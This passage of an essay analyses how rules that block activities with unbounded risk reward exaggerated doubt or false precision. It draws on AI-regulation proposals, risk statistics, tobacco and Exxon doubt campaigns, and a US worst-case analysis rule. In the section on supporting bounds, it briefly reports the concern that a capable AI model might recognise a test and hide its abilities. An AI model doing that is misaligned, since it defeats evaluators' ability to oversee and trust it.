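# Exaggerated doubt and false precision under a rule that blocks activities whose risk cannot be bounded

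## The rule and the two ways to game it

Regulators sometimes have to decide about an activity whose developer cannot tell them how likely it is to end in catastrophe. They can allow it until someone shows that it is dangerous, or block it until someone shows that the risk is small enough. A *disqualification rule* requires them to block it if nobody can credibly bound its risk, even when nobody has shown any harm. Several people have called for something close to this for advanced AI. Governments have faced similar choices before in environmental reviews, drug approvals, reactor safety and bank capital requirements.

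A rule that blocks activities whose risk cannot be bounded gives both sides a reason to misstate the uncertainty. Opponents of an activity gain by making the doubt look large, and supporters by producing a small, exact number, whether or not their knowledge supports one.

A *bound* is a defended upper limit on the probability of a harm, not a best estimate. An engineer may believe that a valve fails once in a million uses and still be unable to defend any limit lower than once in a thousand. A *risk threshold* is the highest risk at which an activity may go ahead, so a developer passes when the bound lies below the threshold. The *default outcome* is whether the activity goes ahead or stops when the evidence is inconclusive. The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence that changes the default outcome. For example, a new kitchen chair goes on sale unless somebody shows a defect,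 but the maker of a new medicine must make a case for it before selling it.

Economists since Frank Knight in 1921 have also distinguished risk from uncertainty. A car insurer deals with risk, because long records of crashes give odds that everyone can accept. Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, means that no agreed probability exists. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) imagines an agency facing such uncertainty. Its scientists report a substantial chance of enormous harm from a new technology, and most researchers in the field agree, but nobody can put a number on that chance. Tokson thinks the agency may act. He appeals to a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But he reserves it for cases where the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial, which already takes a rough judgement of probability. He also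 allows that regulators might hold back because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. A disqualification rule is stricter, because it fixes the answer before anyone has judged the probability or weighed the benefits against the harms.

There is a decent argument for putting the burden of proof on one side. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and put the burden on the prosecution, because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. Price concludes that the larger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. To the objection that a big enough imagined disaster would prohibit almost anything, he replies that people have to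 rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Relying on expertise seems reasonable in a public debate, but it is a weaker answer for a written rule, because under the rule some of the people raising the concern may stand to gain from doing so.

### Who has asked for the rule in AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, has argued for both the burden and the limit in such a rule. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He compared this with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He named no numerical limit, and he conceded that "safe" is currently too general and ill-defined a requirement.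 As a minimum, he proposed proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or divulging classified information.

Russell gave the number two years later, in pretrial testimony on 2 December 2025 in the case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the background risk from asteroids. When lawyers asked whether the actual risk could reliably be put as a percentage, he said that this is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

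In a talk in Munich, Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell called for developers to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold. For extinction, Russell again mentioned one in 100 million, and he compared it with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, which is ten million times higher.

These demands differ in strength. Requiring a number is weaker than banning an activity for lack of one, because a regulator can read the number and license the activity anyway. In his testimony, Russell only names a level of risk that people would tolerate. In his Senate statement, he would bar release without proof, but the proofs he lists concern particular behaviours and would not add up to a bound on catastrophe. He says himself that they are necessary but not sufficient. Only the Munich version, which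 comes from a newspaper column, is a disqualification rule. Combined with his answer to the lawyers, it would mean that no developer of the most advanced systems could pass today. Russell may well accept that, since he told the Senate that strict requirements would push developers into research on making their systems predictable.

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, is more explicit. Miotti, who works at the campaign group Control AI, addressed his proposals to the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. He sorts AI projects by the amount of computation used to train them. Below a "danger threshold", developers would carry on as usual. Above it, governments would prohibit development unless the developer supplied affirmative evidence that extinction risk was acceptably low. Only a single international consortium could build above a higher "moratorium threshold", which he would start at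 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT by his estimate.

So the disqualification rule itself covers Miotti's middle band. In the top band, a company's evidence would make no difference. Miotti leaves it to the consortium to set a probability for extinction, though he points to nuclear regulators' numerical risk assessments as a model. He also concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If they don't, the middle band would be as closed as the top one, at least at first.

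In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) also puts the onus on developers, though he does not draft a rule. He holds that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new models and that developers should convincingly demonstrate, before deployment, that the risk is small. He declines to say how small, but he reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%. That figure is about two million times Russell's, though the two are not directly comparable because Aaronson's covers the whole course of AI development and Russell's covers a single year. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle their disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

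Some AI developers' policies already include a milder provision, a *"cannot rule out" trigger*. It requires stricter safeguards when testers cannot exclude a dangerous capability, even if they have not proved it is present.

### What it takes to support a bound

The cleanest way to support a bound is to try the thing many times and count failures. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials and never fails. If its true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

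(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A limit of one in a million therefore needs about three million clean trials.

Some industries can do this. Price puts commercial aviation at about 100,000 flights a day, so airlines run about three million trials a month. The Space Shuttle had flown only 24 missions before the *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, and 24 clean flights support a 95% limit of roughly 12%. NASA's managers nonetheless told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, which would have taken some 300,000 clean launches to demonstrate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who surveyed NASA's engineers for the same inquiry, found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100. The flight record could hardly distinguish between the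 two figures, because 24 clean flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a nearly 100% chance if the managers were. Describing the shuttle's risk as 1 in 100,000 on that evidence would be *false precision*, which means stating a risk more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation and prompt a model will meet after release, and that for months users of GPT-4 kept finding capabilities nobody had known about. Three million prompts from one company's test team are very different from three million independent samples of what the public will type. A worse problem, he adds, is that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can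 do, in which case the tester would learn very little from a clean result.

A bound is also meaningless until someone defines what counts as one trial (a flight, a year, a release), and that choice can hide much of the risk. Häggström warns that a company that accepted a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its competitors. After 35 such releases, the chance of having avoided harm every time falls below one half.

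Russell's limit of one in 100 million applies to each year of the whole world's exposure. Supporting it with direct evidence would take 300 million years without a failure, and nobody would survive the first failure to record it. Regulators of smaller disasters face a similar problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers do not fly a new design for the three billion hours needed to show this directly, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts and how the parts depend on each other. Bounds this low therefore depend on reasoning that may be wrong.

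### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from that. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. What the report supplies, they argue, is the probability of the catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision-maker needs is then

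P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

On the right, P(X | A) is the report's own figure, P(not A) is the chance of a flaw, and P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if there is one. *Model uncertainty*, in a broad sense, is the chance that the argument or model behind a risk figure is wrong. Ord and colleagues prefer to divide it into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may omit something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

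They take a very solid-looking argument, give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and suppose that even then the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The numbers are:

P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The corrected risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If a regulator has set the threshold at 10^−8, the claimed risk of 10^−9 passes by a factor of ten, and the corrected risk fails by a factor of a hundred.

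Almost all of the corrected figure comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original estimate is almost useless. If the developer's engineers lower it from 10^−9 to 10^−12, the total still comes to one in a million. An extreme example comes from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could produce a black hole that destroys the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford event of less than 10^−40. Nobody is anywhere near that sure that a chain of physical reasoning is correct, so the figure is almost no help in deciding how worried to be. The collider may still be perfectly safe.

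To pass the 10^−8 threshold, the developer would need the chance of a flaw in the argument to be below about one in 110,000, assuming the risk if it is flawed stays at one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments fail and found only rough proxies. One statistical model estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones. Given error rates of 1–2% in hospital drug doses, they also thought an error rate of one in a thousand for simple calculations was not unreasonable. These figures make one in 110,000 look optimistic for a single argument, but they are a poor guide to any particular safety case, which may have had far more or far fewer hostile readers than an ordinary paper. There is no similar proxy for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and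 colleagues say is generally the harder of the two probabilities to evaluate.

They consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it, and reply that when the claimed figure is already tiny, practically any alternative is higher. The correction also lowers very high estimates, so an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should lose some force once we allow that it may contain a mistake. Anyone who uses the formula against developers should accept this too.

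Another objection, which matters more for a disqualification rule, is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never reaches zero and a regulator could keep refusing forever. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument shrinks the doubt, and that a small remainder is acceptable when it is small enough for the stakes. In their example, suppose a second argument has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. If the two are truly independent, both fail only once in a million cases, and the total drops to about 2 × 10^−9, so the activity passes. But if a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other even 10% likely, say because both teams trusted the same measurement, the total is about 10^−7 and the activity fails again. The decision then depends on how independent the two arguments are, which is another number nobody can measure well.

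### Which exaggeration pays

Under a stop-by-default rule, the result can depend on two quantities for which there is little data. An opponent might put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 100, which is within the range of the retraction estimates, and the chance of disaster after a flaw at 1 in 10, for a total of one in a thousand. A developer can leave out the flaw and report one in a billion. A slightly more careful developer can include it, put the chance of disaster at one in a million even if the argument failed, and arrive at two in a billion, which still passes. The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of a million without any new facts about the technology.

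*Exaggerated doubt* is real uncertainty that someone presents as larger, or more relevant to the decision, than the evidence supports. *Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty that a party creates or prolongs and gains from, whatever it believes. The two can overlap but need not. A company that pays for redundant studies to keep a question open manufactures doubt even if each study is honest. A campaigner who overstates a real gap in the evidence exaggerates doubt but may have nothing to gain.

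Neither doubt nor precision belongs to one side. Which of them pays depends on the default outcome:

| | Doubt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Pays if the activity goes ahead by default: objectors cannot prove harm while the question stays open | Pays if the activity stops by default: a low, exact figure looks like the missing bound |
| **Opponent** | Pays if the activity stops by default: the developer cannot defend a bound while the question stays open | Pays if the activity goes ahead by default: a high, exact figure looks like proof of harm |

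Changing the default therefore swaps the two sides' tactics but keeps the incentive to exaggerate. The tobacco company whose internal memo described doubt as its product was selling cigarettes under a go-ahead default. If the law had kept cigarettes off the market until someone bounded their risk, the same company would have wanted certainty, and its critics could have asked for one more study without hurting their case. The table predicts which side will say that the science is settled, but it simplifies, since a developer under a stop default will also want to cast doubt on its opponents' estimate of a flaw.

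Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how AI developers could game a risk threshold. They favour thresholds in principle, partly because a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But they warn that thresholds may also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that companies can use the subjectivity of the process to get the results they want with "an added veneer of plausibility". The incentive is strongest when the estimate directly decides whether a model is released, and weaker when it only helps to set a limit on capabilities. Partly for this reason, but mainly because AI risk estimates are so unreliable, they want thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them.

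They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into stages and having a different person estimate each one. For a biological attack, the stages would be the idea and the agent's acquisition, growth, formulation and release. An assessor who sees only one stage cannot easily manipulate the total. But errors multiply across stages, so if all five assessors give half the true figure, the product is 32 times too low.

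None of this shows that anyone has exaggerated. A developer with reason to understate a risk may have measured it correctly, and a campaigner who would benefit from doubt may be right that the evidence is poor. Price regards attacks on the motives of people who raise warnings as noise that decision-makers should ignore unless it bears on the credibility of the advice. Establishing exaggeration requires comparing what people claimed with what the evidence supported at the time. Judging their honesty requires some record of what they privately believed.

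*Backtesting*, which means comparing earlier risk forecasts with what then happened, can sometimes expose a bad forecast. Even the shuttle's short record allows a crude version. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per launch, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. On the engineers' figure, it was about 22%. The loss of a shuttle within those 25 flights is therefore strong evidence that the managers' number did not describe the shuttle they were flying, though it cannot show whether they believed the number.

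## Tobacco and fossil fuels: doubt that kept products on sale

The American cigarette companies left an unusually full record of what they privately believed about their product. They operated under the opposite of a disqualification rule. Cigarettes were already on sale when the evidence on lung cancer built up in the early 1950s, and they would stay on sale until somebody made a strong enough case against them. The companies could therefore keep selling cigarettes for as long as the argument was unresolved.

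### The Frank Statement and the research money

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) traces the tobacco companies' alarm to two events. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors in New York completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of the big companies met in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. They also agreed not to advertise their own brands as less risky than their competitors', according to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the federal government's later case against the industry. Advertising a safer filter would have meant admitting that cigarettes were risky.

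The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* ran on 4 January 1954 as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. Its sponsors wrote that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They added that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They promised to pay for research led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute", with advisers who had no interest in the cigarette business.

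Some of this was defensible in January 1954. Even Kessler (2006), the trial judge who ruled against the industry in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists had reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, when the Surgeon General's report settled the matter. But she also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally during those years. The sponsors also went further than the doubt allowed when they wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", which does not follow from a lack of proof that they were. This is exaggerated doubt in the strict sense, because the sponsors presented real uncertainty as reassurance. They then kept the question "open" for more than forty years, long after the uncertainty had gone.

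Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm, ran the promised research committee on the industry's behalf, one floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for "special projects" intended to produce results that helped the industry and expert witnesses for lawsuits. Kessler devoted part of her judgment to the lawyers' involvement in these projects.

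Some of the science was sound. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was true and useful, but it also gave the companies another cause of lung cancer to point to. A reader who checked Hueper's work would have found no errors and missed why the industry liked it.

By the time the argument moved to secondhand smoke, the tobacco companies were writing about research much as they wrote about advertising. The D.C. Circuit describes internal documents in which they worried that they lacked "objective science" on their side and that their own studies might produce unfavorable results. They set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to pay for studies that would appear independent, and used other organizations to generate what they called "marketable science".

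### What the memos show

The best-known sentence in the record, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document belonging to the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* lists its author as unknown. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes the document as a proposal to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. The writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking to disease, and also a way to establish a controversy.

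People usually stop quoting there, but the writer went on to say that a controversy would give the company an opening to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The memo proves that somebody at the company wanted to produce doubt, which is enough to call the doubt manufactured. It doesn't prove that the writer thought cigarettes were deadly, and he or she may have believed the industry's claims.

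In May 1972, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote a memo to its president. In the extract that SourceWatch reproduces, he said the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, which included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He also listed encouraging objective research, which makes sense for an industry that gains from delay.

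### The racketeering judgment

The United States sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. The government had to prove a pattern of fraud by people acting together. The non-jury trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. Judge Kessler heard 84 witnesses in person, read written testimony from 162, and admitted almost 14,000 exhibits.

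In August 2006 she found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful, and they had suppressed research that contradicted these denials. She did not accept everything the government alleged. For example, she found no proof that the companies had deliberately held back workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

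Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a company can intend something only through the people who work for it. When it asked the Supreme Court to take the case, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that nobody had alleged or found that any individual said something they believed to be false. If that were right, the companies would have made false statements for decades without anyone lying.

The appeal judges had already rejected this. They agreed that intent must belong to particular officers or employees, but held that a court can infer it from circumstances. A few of the examples in the D.C. Circuit ruling come close to direct proof. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his vice-president for research had given him information to the contrary two years earlier. The Tobacco Institute's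 head of public relations warned its president that their basic position left them open to the accusation, and perhaps a ruling, that they were using "false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes. Reynolds advertised the link between smoking and disease as "an open controversy" twenty-eight years after its scientists had called the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes well established.

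Most of the evidence was less direct. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a colleague there who denied that smoking caused disease, and that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence, not whether it was valid. Kessler thought it absurd to suppose that such senior people did not know what their own laboratories had found. That inference seems right for the 1970s and later, when the outside evidence was also overwhelming, but it is weaker for 1954, when an executive could have read the studies and honestly hoped they were mistaken.

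The appeal court upheld most of the judgment, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010 (*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*). But the government never recovered the profits, because the appeal court had ruled in 2005, during the trial, that the racketeering law did not allow it to. The companies did settle separately with the states. Still, a manufacturer considering the same strategy would see that the government proved the fraud in 2006 but could not use that case to recover the profits.

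The tobacco case also involved false precision. Companies sold "light" and "low tar" cigarettes based on laboratory measurements, and R.J. Reynolds argued, correctly, that the labels accurately summarised the results of the standard test. But people who switched to a weaker cigarette drew harder on it, took more puffs or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar than the machine measured. The companies understood this, and for some time understood it better than government regulators did. Based on the previous section's table, we would expect a developer whose product stays on sale by default to exaggerate doubt, but the tobacco companies used false precision as well. Doubt helped them against regulators, and exact, low tar figures helped keep worried smokers from quitting.

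### How real results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues asked whether a campaign of this kind could work on people who reason well. Historians can show that the industry spread doubt and that regulation came late, but the delay might have happened anyway, because smoking was popular and the companies gave money to politicians. The researchers therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist and keep everything else the same.

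In the model, a group of scientists compares two options. Option A is known to work half the time. Option B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or worse than A. For tobacco, believing that B is better stands for accepting that cigarettes are harmful. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times, then all the scientists share results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no trials, and update in the same way on what they hear from some of the scientists.

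The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without faking any, passes on to the policy makers only those in which B came out worse than A.

A policy maker is trying to judge whether B succeeds 55% or 45% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so the change in the odds depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If the true rate is 55%, a scientist who tries B ten times gets a difference of +1 on average (5.5 successes and 4.5 failures). But about 26% of such small studies have fewer than five successes, and the average difference in these is about −3.

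If twenty scientists all test B, each round produces about five misleading studies, which the propagandist forwards for a combined score of about −16. A policy maker who listens directly to ten of the scientists gets +10 from them, so ends the round less convinced of the truth than before. The policy maker would need to hear from at least sixteen of the twenty to outweigh the propagandist. In simulations with these settings, Weatherall and colleagues found that the scientists could reach the right answer while policy makers who heard from too few of them became convinced of the wrong one.

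Larger studies would leave the propagandist much less to work with. If each scientist ran 100 trials, only about 13% of studies would mislead, an average study would score +10, and listening to two scientists would be enough to beat the propagandist. With 1,000 trials each, fewer than one study in a thousand would mislead, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to forward.

The other tactic in the model, which also involves no faked data, is to run studies and publish only the convenient ones. This works best when the studies are as small as possible. Suppose the propagandist has enough money for 1,000 trials. A single large study would almost certainly favour B, so the propagandist would have to leave it unpublished. A thousand studies of one trial each would produce about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish all of them.

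| Condition | Passing on other people's results | Running and selecting one's own studies |
|---|---|---|
| Small studies | Easier, if the scientists' studies are small | Easier, if the propagandist's studies are small |
| More scientists, but policy makers hear from the same number | Often easier, because there are more misleading results to pass on | Harder |
| Policy makers hear from more scientists | Harder | Harder |
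| A larger true difference between the options | Harder | Harder |
| More money for the propagandist | Makes little difference, because others pay for the research | Easier |

Selective sharing often achieves more for the money, since it is cheap and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry-funded. Journalists can have a similar effect without intending to mislead. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result for each side every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen two results chosen at random. For nearly forty years, American broadcasting rules required something like this balance on controversial topics.

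The policy makers in the model are rational only in a narrow sense. They never ask why they are receiving particular studies, and they may count a study twice if both a scientist and the propagandist share it with them. The propagandist was weaker without this double counting. Real officials can discount a source with a stake in the outcome, which Weatherall and colleagues suggest as a remedy but do not model. The model also assumes unbiased scientists and leaves out lobbying and campaign donations. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that modelling cannot show that the strategy delayed tobacco regulation, but that together with the historical record it makes this much more likely.

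The model's policy makers hold beliefs but never make decisions, which also matters for a disqualification rule. Their initial scepticism acts partly like a default that lets an activity go ahead. But the mathematics doesn't require the propagandist to be a manufacturer. A campaigner could mislead a regulator in the same way by forwarding only the frightening results.

### What the oil companies planned and what Exxon predicted

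Oil and coal had the same advantage as cigarettes, because countries would go on burning them unless governments acted. In April 1998, a few months after governments had agreed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a group working with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a *Global Climate Science Communications Plan*. The group would claim victory when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when people promoting the treaty on the basis of existing science appeared "out of touch with reality". It proposed recruiting and training five scientists to speak to the media, and setting up a data centre at a cost of $5 million over two years.

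The plan shows that its drafters wanted to make uncertainty more prominent for political ends. It is weak evidence that they lied, because climate science in 1998 did contain real uncertainties and the drafters may have thought the public underrated them. Showing bad faith would require evidence of what the companies' own experts were telling them.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all the known warming projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and journal articles, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. It made the comparison both directly and after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse-gas levels. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matched the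 independent academic and government forecasts of the time. Their average score was about 72%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, compared with 38% to 66% for the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988.

Exxon's executives said very different things in public. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

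The accuracy of Exxon's forecasts, though striking, is limited evidence of dishonesty, because nobody at the company in 1982 could have known that a forecast would turn out right, and a lucky guess would get the same score as a good model. The stronger evidence is that Exxon's leaders told the public the science was too uncertain to act on while its own scientists kept reaching roughly the same answer as other scientists. The company did not hide all of this work, since its scientists published part of it in journals, and ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew one thing and said another. I think the contrast between the internal numbers and the public statements is hard to explain innocently, but it is weaker than the tobacco evidence because there is no equivalent of the Tobacco Institute letter.

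### When wider uncertainty strengthens the case for action

The campaigns relied on the idea that uncertainty is a reason to wait. Lewandowsky, Risbey, Smithson and colleagues (2014) argued in *Scientific Uncertainty and Climate Change* that uncertainty about warming is usually a reason to act, because each degree of warming does more harm than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that damage equals the square of the warming. If scientists are certain of 3 °C, the damage is 9 units. If they think 2 °C and 4 °C equally likely, the average warming is still 3 °C, but the expected damage is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. If the range widens to 1 °C or 5 °C, it is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. In general, for this curve,

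expected damage = (average warming)² + variance

The variance measures how spread out the possibilities are. Any increase in uncertainty raises the expected damage, because an outcome below the average reduces damage by less than an outcome equally far above the average increases it.

The argument depends on the average staying the same. A sceptic who thinks the models overestimate warming is proposing a lower average as well as a wider range, and equal chances of 1 °C and 3 °C would give an expected damage of only 5. The sceptic then needs evidence that the models overestimate warming, and their uncertainty alone does not show this. A full comparison would also have to include the cost of cutting emissions, which is uncertain too.

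Opponents of a technology can also abuse this reasoning. The increase from 9 to 13 in the example came from widening the range, without any new information about the climate. Under a rule that stops an activity by default, someone can therefore raise the expected harm by exaggerating the spread of possible outcomes, without changing the best estimate.

### How far the messages change people's minds

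*Manufacturing Doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk, Filippidis and colleagues, 2022) tested one of the industry's oldest techniques, which is to mention other possible causes of the harm a product does. In five randomized trials, members of an online panel read messages about tobacco, fossil fuels, alcohol and sugary drinks. Across the trials, 3,284 people read a message from an industry-sponsored organisation and 3,297 read one from an independent organisation. Everyone then answered a question about the product's risk.

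People who had read the industry's message were more likely to be unsure of the risk or confidently wrong about it (pooled odds ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). For example, if 25% of the independent group had been unsure or wrong, about 35% of the industry group would have been. The effect was larger among people who said they knew little about the subject (2.24) than among those who considered themselves very knowledgeable (1.28).

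This is a considerable effect for a single short message. But the trials compared industry messages with messages from independent organisations, so part of the gap may come from the independent messages teaching people something rather than the industry messages confusing them. The trials also measured answers straight after reading. The tobacco companies repeated their message for decades while contrary news increased, and we cannot determine the net effect of those two influences from such trials.

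### How the documents came out

In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed the evidence linking smoking to diseases such as cancer was inconclusive. Less than a month later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, the University of California, San Francisco received a box of several thousand pages of confidential Brown & Williamson papers, which a paralegal at one of the company's law firms had copied. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* identifies the paralegal as Merrell Williams. It describes one of the papers, a 1963 memo by the company's general counsel, as a sign that top executives already knew of the dangers. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back. In July 1995 the American Medical Association's journal published a series of articles on them, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, which also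 drew on papers from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco.

Lawsuits then made far more tobacco company documents public than the leak had. Courts can compel a company to hand over its files, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies. Fewer internal documents about climate are public. The 1998 plan reached the public through a leak to the *New York Times*, and much of the evidence on Exxon came from journalists and researchers working through company papers and archives.

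This kind of proof depends on people having written things down and on the papers surviving. Kessler found that tobacco employees and lawyers had destroyed documents and concealed research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*, eleven Philip Morris executives and officers broke a court order requiring them to preserve evidence during her case. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each, or $2.75 million in all. The fine may have cost the company less than the missing records would have, if they were as damaging as the ones that survived.

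## The American worst-case analysis rule, 1978 to 1986

Tobacco and oil companies gained from open questions because their products stayed on sale while people argued. An American regulation put federal agencies in the opposite position from July 1979 to May 1986. An agency that lacked important knowledge about the harm a project might do had to analyse the worst case before going ahead, and opponents could stop the project in court if the analysis was missing or inadequate.

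President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. It requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or approving a port. The statement describes the expected effects and compares the proposal with alternatives, so that officials and the public can see this information before the agency decides.

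The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued binding regulations under the Act in November 1978. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, covered what an agency had to do when it did not know the effects. The Council reprinted the original text in the Federal Register (1986) when it replaced it. It had four steps:

1. The agency had to say plainly that information was missing or that the science was uncertain.
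2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, the agency had to obtain it, unless the overall cost was "exorbitant".
3. If essential information cost too much, or if nobody knew how to obtain information that was important to the decision, the agency had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it then decided to go ahead, it had to add a "worst case analysis" to the statement and indicate how likely or unlikely that case was.

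*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman 1989) describes an example the Council gave in 1981. An agency that did not know how many young fish a cooling-water plant would suck in had to consider the possible loss of the commercial or sport fishery. The agency could still build the plant after considering that loss. The regulation resembled a disqualification rule only in that missing knowledge triggered it, without any proof of harm. It set no risk threshold and forbade nothing.

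In the Federal Register (1985), the Council admitted that nothing in the official record explained why it had chosen a worst-case analysis. The Council had apparently wanted to keep agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight.

### The Galveston oil port

In 1978 a city utility and a private company applied for permits to deepen the channels into Galveston Bay, Texas, and build a terminal for supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons. The tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000. The bay is the state's largest estuary, and 98% of the Texas commercial fishing industry relied on fish that spend part of their lives there.

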